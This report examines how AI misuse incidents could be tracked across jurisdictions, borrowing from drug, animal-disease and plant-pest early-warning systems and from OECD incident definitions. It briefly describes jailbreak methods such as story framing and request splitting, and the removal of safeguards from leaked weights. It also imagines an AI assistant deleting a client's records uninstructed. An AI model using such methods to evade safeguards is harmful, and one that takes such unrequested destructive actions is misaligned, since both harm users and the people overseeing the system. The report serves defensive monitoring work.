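# Early warning and incident tracking for AI misuse across jurisdictions

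## Background: what early-warning systems do and what counts as an AI incident

An early-warning system collects signals of a new threat, checks and assesses them, and alerts those who can act. Governments and international bodies run such systems for epidemics, animal diseases and new drugs, where a threat that first appears in one country may soon appear in others. Much of their output is bulletins, which are periodic or urgent notices to authorities in several countries about current threats. Databases, reporting laws and many proposals address harms that involve artificial intelligence (AI), but no established international bulletin appears to sort AI incidents by whether they last, how far they spread and whether they return. This report therefore uses the drug and disease systems as analogies. How well they fit AI is an open question, and some parts may fit better than others.

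An early-warning system works in five steps: detection, verification, assessment, notice and follow-up. Detection happens when somebody notices something unusual, such as a compound that a laboratory cannot identify. Verification establishes whether the report is true. In assessment, specialists judge how much harm the threat could do and to whom. Notice means passing their judgement to people who can use it. Follow-up covers whatever comes afterwards, such as further monitoring, legal controls and corrections of the record.

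The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, following World Health Organization (WHO) definitions, uses separate terms for a report at different stages of this process, which keeps unverified rumours from being confused with confirmed threats. The terms appear in *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*, a study of disease surveillance in the Doolo zone of Ethiopia. A signal is unverified information, possibly a rumour, about an acute health risk. It becomes an event once it is verified. An event becomes an alert only if an assessment shows that it requires a response, which may be an investigation, an intervention or a communication.

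### New drugs in the European Union

The European Union (EU) has run an early-warning system for new psychoactive substances since 1997. These are mind-altering drugs that the United Nations (UN) drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 do not cover but that may pose similar health or social risks. Governments set up the system after ecstasy and related synthetic drugs took them by surprise around 1990. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) in Lisbon coordinates the work. It took over from the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA) in July 2024 under *Regulation 2023/1322* (2023).

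Forensic laboratories identify most new substances by analysing police or customs seizures, according to the EMCDDA's operating guidelines for the system. (The guidelines predate the current regulation, which keeps most of the procedure.) Hospitals, poison centres, drug-checking services and online forums can also provide the first sign. The finding goes to the national focal point, the office in each country that gathers drug information for the agency, or to the country's liaison unit with Europol, the EU's police agency. EU law requires each member state to ensure that both offices report what they have "in a timely manner and without undue delay".

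The agency then verifies the finding by comparing the substance with the legal definition, consulting the scientific and patent literature, and examining the laboratory's measurements, which the reporting country has to supply. These measurements are important because laboratories usually have no reference sample of a new substance. If the substance meets the definition, the agency sends the whole network a formal notification with the substance's names and properties and the methods for identifying it. Laboratories elsewhere in Europe can then add it to their routine screening and look for a drug they might not have been able to recognise before.

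None of this requires that anybody has come to harm. The notification opens a period of monitoring, during which agency staff watch for poisonings and other signs of danger. If the agency, the European Commission or a majority of member states comes to think that the substance may pose risks at EU level, a fixed timetable begins:

1. The agency asks Europol, the European Medicines Agency and other EU bodies for what they know, and submits an initial report within five weeks of those requests. National focal points have two weeks to answer its questions.
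2. The Commission has two weeks to decide whether to request a full risk assessment.
3. The agency's Scientific Committee assesses the health and social risks, and the agency delivers the result within six weeks, unless the Commission grants an extension.
4. The Commission may then add the substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug. Under the procedure in the EMCDDA guidelines, member states have up to six months to bring their own laws into line.

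The first three stages take at most thirteen weeks if nobody extends them, but few substances go that far. According to the EMCDDA, member states notified 676 new substances between May 2005 and November 2018, and the agency assessed the risks of 23 of them, or about 3 per cent. Of those 23, 18 came under control throughout the EU, and the UN system took up the other five. For the great majority of substances, the system in practice produced a notice and continued monitoring.

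Thirteen weeks is too long to wait during a wave of poisonings, so the regulation adds a rapid drug alert system. Focal points must tell the agency immediately about any serious drug-related risk, and the agency sends targeted warnings to the national authorities concerned. The Council of the EU has published a statement confirming the system's launch. The older guidelines already distinguished notices by urgency. An alert requires immediate attention, while a formal notification, an advisory or a background briefing may not. Recipients may use all of these notices in their own work but may not publish them without the agency's permission. The guidelines also let a country retract a mistaken report with the agency's agreement.

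### New drugs at the United Nations

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has run a global system, the Early Warning Advisory, since June 2013. It collects data on a different basis from the EU's system. UNODC's *Current NPS Threats VI* describes the advisory as a "voluntary online data system" to which laboratories, states and partner organisations send findings, some regularly and some as they arise. Laboratories report by choice, but some of the data from governments comes through an annual questionnaire that UNODC calls mandatory. UNODC's *What is the Early Warning Advisory?* lists this questionnaire as a source alongside several hundred drug laboratories in over 100 countries and territories, occasional global surveys and data-sharing partners.

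The database draws on almost 500 sources, and staff update it every week (UNODC, *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024*, 2025). There is far more evidence that a drug is present than of the harm it does. By August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported new substances to UNODC (UNODC, 2026). The toxicology cases in its threat report on 2024, which show what the drugs did to people, came from only 20 laboratories in 13 countries, as UNODC (2025) acknowledged. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers the whole life of the system and the second a single year's report, but the difference is large.

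Anyone can view a summary dashboard of the results, but UNODC limits chemical and toxicological detail to registered users such as forensic chemists, customs officers and health workers. UNODC also issues periodic reports and warnings about single substances. Its warning on cychlorphine, a synthetic opioid, combined laboratory evidence of the drug's potency with an account of where it had been found. UNODC also observed that detections of cychlorphine's chemical family had increased after China placed controls on another family of opioids in July 2025.

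The advisory cannot ban substances. Other UN bodies handle the follow-up. A WHO expert committee reviews substances and recommends controls, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, in which governments set UN drug policy, decides whether to adopt them. UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026) reports that the commission placed three substances under international control in March 2026. WHO (2026) noted that countries must now apply control measures to them. The regional and global systems also take account of each other. The EU does not carry out its own risk assessment of a substance if the WHO committee has already published its review and recommendation, unless the data suggest a particular need for one.

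### Routine indicators and unexpected events

Public health specialists distinguish two ways of watching for threats. In indicator-based surveillance, doctors and laboratories regularly report cases that meet a case definition, the written criteria for counting a report as an instance of a given threat. In event-based surveillance, staff collect any information that may point to a danger, such as a news story, a rumour or a phone call from a worried laboratory.

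Indicator-based and event-based surveillance partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Indicator reports are usually credible, because health workers are instructed to report only cases that fit the definition, but they arrive after a patient has sought care. Event reports may arrive earlier but need checking, according to the comparison in *Event-based Surveillance*, a page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A routine count includes only what somebody has already defined, whereas event-based surveillance does not necessarily follow case definitions (MEASURE Evaluation, *Health Information System Strengthening*). An event-based system in WHO's Western Pacific Region recorded 2,396 events between July 2008 and June 2017. Infectious diseases in humans and animals made up 73 per cent of them, and the rest concerned something else (*Regional event-based surveillance in WHO’s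 Western Pacific Region*).

The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how states report health emergencies, call for both methods, according to a summary on ReliefWeb, a humanitarian information service. The EU drug system also uses both. Countries send individual case reports throughout the year and totals each January, while agency staff scan news and social media in several languages. The staff treat everything they find there as unofficial, even if the original source is a government department, and ask the focal point in the country concerned to confirm it.

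For AI, event-based surveillance is the easier of the two to set up because it can begin with press reports. Routine indicators would require agreement on what to count. One possibility is the number of accounts that AI companies close each month for a particular kind of fraud. These counts would be comparable across companies only if all of them applied the same case definition.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

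The most widely discussed definitions on the AI side come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does much of its work through common standards. They took over 18 months of deliberation among experts and government representatives, according to the OECD's own account, *Name it to tame it*. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count:

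- injury to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The last category also includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. A serious incident involves death or similarly grave harm, and several small incidents can together count as a serious one.

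An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda include near misses in this category, which are events that almost caused harm and show a weakness others may share. If a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a pharmacist notices in time, that is a near miss. If a patient takes the dose and falls ill, it is an incident. The system's tendency to misread decimal points is a hazard even if nobody has yet received a wrong prescription. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems along seven dimensions, including how far a risk has materialised. It also draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, including on near misses.

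For early warning, the hazard is arguably the more important of the two main categories. The EU drug system starts when a substance is identified, often before any known poisoning, so its nearest AI equivalent would start with hazards. A system that accepted only incidents would record a new technique only after it had harmed someone. Hazards are difficult to classify, however, because of the word "plausibly". A chemist can show that a compound is present in a sample, but reviewers have to judge whether a flaw in a model could plausibly lead to injury, and two competent reviewers may disagree. The OECD definitions do not settle such disagreements. They are also not binding, so each jurisdiction can choose its own scope, and legal definitions of a reportable incident differ.

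### Misuse, jailbreaks and model weights

The OECD definition of an incident covers harm from the use of AI systems, including intentional and unintentional misuse, as well as from malfunctions and from interactions between agentic systems, which can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. For tracking, it is more practical to define misuse narrowly, as a person's use of an AI system to cause harm, and to exclude harmful actions that the system takes uninstructed. A criminal who has a chatbot write fraudulent letters is misusing it, but an office worker whose AI assistant deletes a client's records while carrying out an innocent request is not. The two cases call for different responses, because a criminal who is blocked can change methods or move to another provider, while a fault in a system may recur wherever customers run the same version. Some cases will be mixed, such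 as when a person sets a harmful goal and the system chooses a method the person never had in mind.

Many developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon, and add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. It can be as simple as presenting the request as part of a story or splitting it into parts that each look harmless. A jailbreak is often just text, so anyone who reads it can copy and share it for free.

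Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them secret and let customers use the model only through the company's own service, where staff can fix safeguards or close accounts. If those weights leak, the developer loses that control over the leaked copies, and anyone who has one can try to remove the safeguards.

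Neither case fits the OECD terms neatly. A jailbreak that somebody has posted online but nobody has yet used to do harm looks like a hazard, and it becomes part of an incident when harm follows. A leak of weights also looks like a hazard because it plausibly leads to later harm, but the theft may already have damaged the developer's property. Whether that loss makes the theft an AI incident depends on whether stealing a model's files counts as the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. On a strict reading it probably does not, but two countries that apply the same definition could reasonably classify the same theft differently.

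### Why borders matter

Suppose a company in one country develops a model and rents servers for it in a second. A user in a third country jailbreaks the model and uses its answers to defraud a pensioner in a fourth. The developer may have records of the conversation but not know about the loss, while the pensioner's bank knows about the loss but may not realize that an AI system was involved. Each country may have its own rules on what to report, to whom and how soon, and on which personal data can be sent abroad. No single authority is well placed to see the whole case, or to notice that the same method has harmed people elsewhere.

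*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues that countries should align their reports to a shared format before they build separate schemes, because doing so afterwards would be costly and inefficient. The proposal covers reporting and leaves the response to each country.

The drug early-warning systems show that countries with different laws can exchange reports for decades, but they have advantages that systems for tracking AI misuse may lack. Laboratories in different countries can confirm a compound's chemical structure, whereas a jailbreak's wording can change from one day to the next, and it may work on one version of a model and fail on another. Much of the drug evidence comes from police and public laboratories, while the company that runs an AI model often holds the best records of how people use it. The laboratory data in a drug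 notification help other chemists recognise the substance, but the full text of a jailbreak would help readers use it. An AI bulletin would have to describe some threats in enough detail for defenders to find them without circulating the method.

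## Classifying a threat by persistence, spread and re-emergence

People warned about a new threat will soon want to know whether it is dying out, spreading or returning. Persistence is how continuously reports of a threat arrive after its first detection. Spread is how many jurisdictions, platforms or systems report it, and how fast that number grows. Re-emergence is the return of the same threat after an authority has declared it over or after a set period without reports.

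Three international schemes address parts of this problem. UNODC monitors how long new drugs stay on the market and how many countries find them. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body, sets rules for when a government must report an animal disease and when it may stop reporting it. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty with over 180 parties, has a standard list of terms for describing whether a pest is present in an area.

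### Transient and established drugs

UNODC's Early Warning Advisory collects information on the "emergence, persistence, prevalence and harmfulness" of new psychoactive substances. UNODC uses it to separate transient substances from those that become widely established across markets and regions. The average new substance spends less than two years on a national drug market. The agency's August 2026 notice sets no threshold for any of the four terms, such as a number of months after which a substance counts as established.

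In *The UNODC Early Warning Advisory on New Psychoactive Substances*, Raithelhuber explains that a "new" substance is one that has newly become available in a specific market, and that it need not be a recent invention. A substance that chemists described decades ago can therefore emerge today, and it can be new in one country while already established in another.

The advisory's totals give a rough idea of how many substances persist. By August 2026 countries had reported 1,525 substances since the system began. They reported 698 of these during 2025 and 2026, 110 of them for the first time. So 588 of the recently reported substances were already known, and another 827 known substances did not appear in the recent reports. The data for 2025 and 2026 are preliminary, so some of the 827 may still be reported for those years. The totals also do not show which of the 588 had been on sale continuously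 and which had come back after a gap.

UNODC's *Top ten globally most widespread newly emerged NPS in drug samples* (November 2025) ranks ten new psychoactive substances (NPS) that first appeared in drug samples in 2024 or 2025 by the number of continents where laboratories identified them. For each substance, the table lists the chemical group, the continents, the number of reporting countries, the number of drug samples, their form (such as tablet or powder) and the quarter of the first report.

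Ranking the substances by number of samples would change the order. Delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol acetate, a synthetic cannabinoid, comes first with five continents and 17 countries, but countries had reported only 50 samples of it. Ethylbromazolam, a benzodiazepine, had reached four continents and six countries, with 534 samples. The sample counts are less reliable than the other figures because only a limited number of countries supply them. The continent data also need care, because UNODC's accompanying text places the cannabinoid on every continent but the table does not list it in Africa.

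The table has no column for the latest report, so readers can see when a substance arrived and how far it spread, but not whether the countries that found it first still find it. The table therefore covers emergence, spread and, to some extent, prevalence, but not persistence or harm.

Readers can follow a single substance through the agency's successive notices. Protodesnitazene, one of a family of potent synthetic opioids called nitazenes, was first reported in the first quarter of 2025. By September, UNODC had received more country reports of it than of any other substance new that year. Border and police forces had seized it, and drug-checking services, which test drugs for the public, had found it in samples.

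| Date of UNODC's count | Reporting countries | Continents | Drug samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 4 | 3 | not given |
| 26 November 2025 | 5 | 4 | 169 |
| 6 August 2026 | 9 | 5 | not given |

The list gained one continent, South America, between November and August. The number of countries rose by one in the eight weeks to late November and by four in the next 36 weeks. Both rates are about one new country every two months, so the count grew steadily.

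The comparison has two weaknesses. The November figure counts only countries that found the substance in drug samples, but the August notice does not have this limit, so some of the increase may come from other evidence, such as blood tests. The count is also cumulative, so the total would still be nine even if protodesnitazene had vanished from the first four countries by the summer of 2026.

### Animal diseases and the 24-hour rule

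WOAH keeps a list of important animal diseases. Its rules for reporting them are in WOAH's *Notification of diseases and provision of epidemiological information*, a chapter of its code for land animals that it last updated in 2021. A country's veterinary authority must notify WOAH within 24 hours of any of the following:

1. the first occurrence of a listed disease;
2. the recurrence of a listed disease that the country had eradicated, after a final report declared the earlier event over;
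3. the first occurrence of a new strain of the organism that causes a listed disease;
4. the recurrence of an eradicated strain, again after a final report;
5. a sudden and unexpected change in the distribution of a disease that is already present, or an increase in its incidence, its virulence, or the illness or deaths it causes;
6. the occurrence of a listed disease in an unusual host species.

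These rules apply to a country, a zone within it, or a compartment, which is a group of animals kept under common biosecurity management. A disease can therefore count as a first occurrence in one zone even if other parts of the country have had it for years. Countries must also notify WOAH of emerging diseases that are not yet on the list.

A country should report the organism that causes a listed disease even if the infected animal shows no clinical signs. In the OECD's terms, this is closer to reporting a hazard than an incident.

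The rules on recurrence correspond to re-emergence, and the rule on sudden change covers spread within a country. Countries report persistence in weekly updates after an urgent notice, but persistence does not itself trigger a notice. The updates continue until the country has eradicated the disease or the situation has become "sufficiently stable", and the country then submits a final report. A stable disease moves to the reports that every country sends twice a year.

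WOAH groups related outbreaks of the same disease into one "event", which runs from the first notification to the final report. It tells the officials who use its reporting system to report a disease without waiting for it to spread, and to include later outbreaks in follow-up reports on the same event instead of filing a new notification for each one.

The number of threats in the system depends heavily on this grouping. WOAH's *Director General Activities Report* (2026) gives 804 immediate notifications and 5,873 follow-up reports for 2025, both the highest ever. Countries also reported 24,052 outbreaks that began that year, or about 30 for each immediate notification. The ratio is approximate because some outbreaks belonged to events that countries had first reported in earlier years. Similarly, an AI incident database could count a fraudulent scheme that deceives 500 people as one event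 or as 500.

### Plant pests: present, absent and transient

The plant-health scheme describes the situation in an area at a given date, whereas WOAH's 24-hour rules deal with changes. The scheme is International Standard for Phytosanitary Measures 8 (ISPM 8). Countries adopted the standard in 1998 and replaced its text in March 2021. The IPPC secretariat has revoked all earlier versions, according to the standard's web page, IPPC's *Determination of pest status in an area* (2025). The current text, IPPC's *Determination of pest status in an area* (2021), has eleven categories.

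| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Present: widely distributed | The pest occurs throughout the area, wherever conditions suit it |
| Present: not widely distributed and not under official control | It occurs in part of the area, and the authorities are not officially controlling it |
| Present: not widely distributed and under official control | It occurs in part of the area, and the authorities are controlling it for a stated purpose |
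| Present: at low prevalence | It occurs in the area, but at a low level as a separate standard defines it |
| Present: except in specified pest free areas | It occurs in the area apart from named parts that are free of it |
| Present: transient | It occurs in the area, but the evidence suggests it will not establish itself |
| Absent: pest not recorded | Surveillance supports its absence, and there is no record of it |
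| Absent: the entire country is pest free | The authorities maintain the whole country as a pest free area |
| Absent: pest records invalid | Records exist, but they are mistaken, unconfirmed or no longer valid |
| Absent: pest no longer present | It was once there, and surveillance indicates that it has gone |
| Absent: pest eradicated | Documented measures removed it, and surveillance confirms that it is still absent |

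"Transient" was added to this list fairly recently. Training slides from IPPC (2016) show that the previous version treated transience as a third category, beside presence and absence. According to IPPC's *Compiled comments* (2020), New Zealand wanted to keep it separate and define it as the detection of a pest that experts do not expect to establish itself. That proposal was not adopted, and a transient pest now counts as present.

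"Transient" also means different things to the drug and plant bodies. UNODC contrasts transient substances with those that become widely established, and only time can show which kind a substance is. For a plant pest, the word is a prediction, so the national plant protection organisation, which alone decides a pest's status in its area, can call a pest transient in the week it is discovered. The organisation needs evidence that the pest will not establish itself, either because the climate or available host plants do not suit it or because the authorities have taken appropriate measures.

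An AI bulletin could use "transient" to mean either that a threat is expected to fade or that reports of it have stopped, but it would have to choose one. A new jailbreak that depended on a fault the developer was about to correct might meet the first definition, but it would meet the second only if reports of it had stopped.

Under the standard, a lack of information due to poor surveillance is not a basis for declaring a pest absent. If the national organisation cannot determine the pest's status, it should say so. The standard also distinguishes a pest that people eradicated from one that disappeared for other reasons, such as a change in climate or farming practice. To declare a pest eradicated, a country needs documents showing what it did and surveillance confirming that the pest remains absent.

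A pest's status does not change when inspectors intercept an insect in a detained shipment or when researchers hold a specimen in quarantine. Even a find in the open may not change it if surveillance confirms that there is no population. A similar rule for AI might exclude a jailbreak that a company's own testers discovered and that nobody outside the company had used. It is less clear whether that would be wise, since other companies might need to hear about the jailbreak.

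Re-emergence has no category of its own. If an eradicated pest returns, its status changes from absent to a category of presence, and a reader who sees only the new status will not know that the pest was once eradicated. But the country must date each status, so anyone who keeps the old entries can reconstruct the history.

### Three simple measures

The three measures below are original to this report and deliberately simple. Each needs only a list of dated reports and the jurisdiction that made each one.

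Persistence is the share of periods since first detection in which at least one report arrived:

persistence = periods with at least one report ÷ all periods since first detection

Suppose a threat produces the following record over a year, where 1 stands for a month with at least one report and 0 for a month with none.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
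| Report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the twelve months have a report, so persistence is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The result depends on the length of the period used. The same record has reports in three of the four quarters, which gives 75 per cent, and in both half-years, which gives 100 per cent. Two bulletins can therefore publish very different figures for the same threat unless they use the same period length.

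Persistence also doesn't reflect which months had reports. A threat reported in each of the first five months and not afterwards would also score 5/12, although it may well be over. So a bulletin should give the date of the latest report beside the percentage.

Spread is the number of jurisdictions that have reported the threat and the time from the first report to the nth jurisdiction's first report. Five countries had reported protodesnitazene by 26 November 2025, at most eleven months after the first report, and nine had reported it by 6 August 2026, at most about nineteen months after the first report. Calculating the exact times would require the date of each country's first report.

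A bulletin should report both the size of an increase and its rate, because threats can rank differently on each. Between UNODC's counts of September and November 2025, the number of countries reporting the cannabinoid at the top of its table rose from 14 to 17. The number rose from nine to 11 for N-isopropylbutylone, a stimulant, and from four to five for protodesnitazene. The cannabinoid gained the most countries, but protodesnitazene grew fastest in proportion, by 25 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the cannabinoid and 22 per cent for N-isopropylbutylone. The numbers are so small that one more country reporting either of the other two substances would have put it ahead of protodesnitazene in rate of growth.

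The starting date can also be uncertain. UNODC's November table places the first report of another nitazene, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene, in the third quarter of 2024, but a 2026 UNODC notice dates it to 2023. The table covers only drug samples, which may explain the difference. Using the earlier date adds at least six months to the time the substance took to reach any given number of countries.

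For AI, the same method could count platforms or models instead of countries. These counts should be kept separate from country counts, because a jailbreak that works on only one popular chatbot may produce reports from 30 countries, while another may work on ten systems even though all its known users live in one country.

A threat re-emerges when a report arrives after a set number of consecutive silent periods. In the record above, months 5 to 10 are silent. If a case closes after six silent months, it closes at the end of month 10, and the report in month 11 is a re-emergence. If the rule requires nine, the case is still open in month 11 and the new report continues it. The same record would produce a notice that the threat had returned only under the six-month rule.

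### When a threat is closed

WOAH leaves the decision to close an event largely to judgement. A country may close it because the disease is gone or because it has settled into a steady pattern. On a reporting form from OIE (2015), as WOAH then abbreviated its name, an official submitting a final report had to mark whether the event had ended. If it had, the official gave an end date. Otherwise, the country kept reporting the disease in its six-monthly reports because the situation was stable.

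These two endings create different reporting duties if the disease flares up again. Under the current rules, a recurrence requires urgent notice only if the disease or strain had been eradicated. A disease that had become stable was still present, so a new flare-up requires urgent notice only if it meets another condition, most likely a sudden and unexpected change. An official who wrongly records a stable disease as eradicated, or the reverse, therefore changes what the country must report later.

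WOAH has been trying to make the distinction clearer. In 2025 it added a marker for stable events to its database and asked countries to use it, beginning with diseases that have an official status or a global strategy. It processed almost 100 such requests in the second half of the year.

WOAH's standards commission has also been revising the chapter, *Notification of diseases and provision of epidemiological information*, to clarify what countries must notify, especially on the stability of events (WOAH, 2026). The February 2026 draft defines a disease as stable when its incidence, illness, deaths and spread have all stabilised. It also specifies that the 24 hours run from confirmation of the event. The commission did not include the draft among the texts for adoption in May 2026 and invited comments on it until 3 July.

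Even the new definition leaves room for judgement, because it does not specify how many weeks of steady figures are enough or how much they may vary. With a fixed silent interval, as in the measure of re-emergence above, two officials with the same record will always reach the same answer. But silence may mean only that nobody filed a report, and it would not count as proof of absence under the plant-health standard.

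An AI bulletin could record how each case closed. "Ended" would mean that somebody had evidence the threat was gone. "Silent" would mean only that the set interval had passed without a report, and "stable" that reports were still arriving at a steady rate. For example, if a developer altered a model and then retried a known jailbreak without success, that would be good evidence that the jailbreak had ended on that version of that model. For every other system, the bulletin might only be able to record "silent".

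The right interval depends on how often reports normally arrive. If a threat produces a report every two or three months, it would count as re-emerging several times a year under a one-month rule, and readers would soon stop paying attention. But a two-year rule would often keep a new drug's case open for longer than the drug was on sale, since the average new drug spends less than two years on a national market. A return after 20 months would also not count as a re-emergence. One reasonable approach is to choose an interval longer than nearly all the gaps between reports of similar past threats.

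Late reports can undo a closure. Suppose that in month 13 a laboratory sends in a finding from month 8 of the record above. The six-month gap splits into gaps of three and two months, persistence for the same year rises from 5/12 to 6/12, and the finding in month 11 no longer counts as a re-emergence. This is likely to be common where some contributors report as they go and others send their figures once a year, as happens in both the UN and EU drug systems. A bulletin should therefore store event and report dates separately and allow notices of re-emergence to be withdrawn.

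### When a variant is still the same threat

All of these measures require someone to decide first which reports concern the same threat. Suppose the reports in months 11 and 12 concern a slightly altered version of the original threat. If the bulletin treats the two versions as one threat, its persistence is 5/12 and it has re-emerged under the six-month rule. If the bulletin treats them as separate, the original has a persistence of 3/12 and has had no further reports, while a new threat emerged in month 11 and has been reported every month since. Readers would probably respond differently to these two accounts.

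WOAH defines each event by its disease organism and, "when appropriate", its strain. Foot and mouth disease has seven serotypes, and officials filling in the 2015 form were asked to name the one they had found. They were also asked when the disease had last occurred, regardless of strain. The two answers complement each other, because a strain can be new to a country that has long experience of the disease.

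The February 2026 draft would replace "strain" with "type, subtype and variant". WOAH's commission made the change mainly for consistency with the rest of its code. Countries would still have to judge which of these levels was relevant.

The draft would also merge the rule on unusual hosts into the rule on sudden change, and require urgent notice when a disease occurred in a "previously unaffected animal host". In comments on the report by WOAH (2026), Norway objected that the provision left room for different interpretations, and proposed limiting urgent notice to hosts that neither WOAH's own texts nor the scientific literature had identified. A rough counterpart in AI is a known jailbreak that starts to work on a model that had resisted it. A bulletin would need a rule for deciding whether to classify this as the spread of an old threat or the start of a new one.

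Chemistry clearly distinguishes individual drugs, because compounds with different structures are different substances. UNODC also counts whole families of drugs, which gives very different results. UNODC's *Increasing availability of nitazenes calls for global response* (2025) counted 26 nitazenes in 30 countries by February 2025. UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026) counted 34 in at least 37 countries a year later. Protodesnitazene, one member of the family, had reached nine countries by August 2026.

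The nitazene family also lasts longer than its members. The first report dates from 2019, so the family has been in UNODC's records for about seven years, far longer than the average substance stays on a national market. If one nitazene disappears and a close relative replaces it, a bulletin that tracks only single substances will record an ending and a new emergence, while one that tracks only the family will record one continuous threat, and a laboratory relying on it might not learn that it needs a new test. UNODC's practice of counting both seems best, and an AI bulletin could follow it by giving each jailbreak its own entry within a broader family of methods.

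Somebody still has to decide where a family ends. For a bulletin meant to help people respond, one practical test is whether the existing defence still works. If a filter that blocks a jailbreak in English also blocks the same request in Portuguese, the two could share an entry. If the translation gets through, defenders need to know, so it would get a separate entry within the family. A drawback of this test is that one company's filter may stop both versions while another's stops only the English one, so the bulletin would have to name a common test or record the result for each company.

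Identity rules also change over time. The plant-health standard allows a country to treat old pest records as invalid if the species has since been reclassified or turns out to have been misidentified. For the same reason, an AI bulletin should keep enough of the original evidence to reclassify old reports. A report that contains only the label "role-play jailbreak" is of little use if experts later divide that group into three.

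### How more testing can look like spread

When more countries report a threat, it may be spreading, or more people may be looking for it. Suppose a new drug makes up a constant 1 per cent of the samples that police seize in each of 20 countries. If each country's laboratory screens 50 samples a year, each has about a 40 per cent chance of finding the drug at least once, so on average about eight countries will report it. If every laboratory screens 300 samples the next year, the chance rises to about 95 per cent and the expected number of reporting countries to 19. The drug will appear to have spread to 11 more countries, although its distribution has not changed.

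Laboratories detect more drugs when their methods improve, just as they do when they test more samples. They usually need a reference standard, a pure specimen of known identity, to confirm what they have found. CFSRE (2026), a warning from a US forensic research centre, linked the growing list of orphines (another family of synthetic opioids) that laboratories detect to the wider availability of these standards. The centre and its partners were also developing tools to search old post-mortem toxicology data for the same compounds. Such a search may show that a drug was circulating before anybody could recognise it, which would mean that it emerged earlier and spread more slowly than the first reports suggested.

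In April 2026 UNODC cautioned that its examples of new drug forms reflected regional differences in analytical capacity, surveillance coverage and reporting practices. A warning can also affect the figures, because some of the laboratories that start screening for a substance after an EU notification will find it. Part of the apparent spread after a notice may therefore come from the extra screening.

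The simplest correction is to publish the number of tests beside the number of findings. In the example above, about 1 per cent of samples are positive in both years, which shows that the drug has not become more common. A second check is to follow a fixed group of countries that could identify the substance throughout the period. If the count rises within that group, the rise cannot be due to a change in which countries could test, though it could still be due to those countries testing more.

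It is just as easy to mistake a lack of testing for the absence of a threat, because a laboratory that stops testing also stops reporting. One remedy is to leave a month blank when nobody looked for the threat and to use 0 only when somebody looked and found nothing. Suppose nobody looked in months 5 to 7 of the twelve-month record. Persistence is then 5/9 instead of 5/12, and only months 8 to 10 count as silent, so the case would still have been open under the six-month rule when the next report came in.

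AI companies could produce both errors. If five companies start scanning their records for a known jailbreak in the same week, perhaps because a bulletin described it, the count of affected platforms may jump from one to six within days. To interpret that jump, the bulletin's operators would need to know when each company began to look, how many conversations it searched and whether it searched older records too.

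## AI incident databases and reporting forms

Calculating a threat's persistence or spread requires records of when and where people reported it. Several organisations already record AI incidents, but mainly to inform policy and help prevent similar harm. The OECD compiles one collection automatically from news articles, and editors compile another, the AI Incident Database, from public submissions. The OECD has also published a standard form that countries could use to make their reports comparable.

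### The OECD's news monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) begins with the output of Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps that follow, as they stood in September 2025:

1. Software retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 of them a day.
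2. A small language model removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events, using a summary of each.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, this time from their content. If the articles point to a different label, the event takes the most common label among them.
4. Another language model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. It works from three articles by different outlets.
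5. The software turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten closest summaries already in the monitor. A language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, the event becomes a new record.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles, so a record shows what the press reported, which may not be what happened. Whether an event is labelled an incident or a hazard can also depend on what journalists emphasize. If a chatbot's bad advice makes a patient ill, but two of the three articles about it focus on the danger to future patients, the monitor may list the event as a hazard.

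The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to enter as a separate event. If newspapers cover a fraud again when the trial begins a year later, it may appear twice unless the fifth step merges the two records. But merging could also group a new fraud with a similar old one, which would hide the threat's return.

The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards the monitor records each day, around 10 and an average of 30, and does not explain the difference. In a presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable. Much of the rise may therefore reflect the growing amount of news about AI.

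### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on members of the public to submit published sources such as news articles, court filings and company disclosures, and on editors to decide what to do with them. In September 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, about four reports per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

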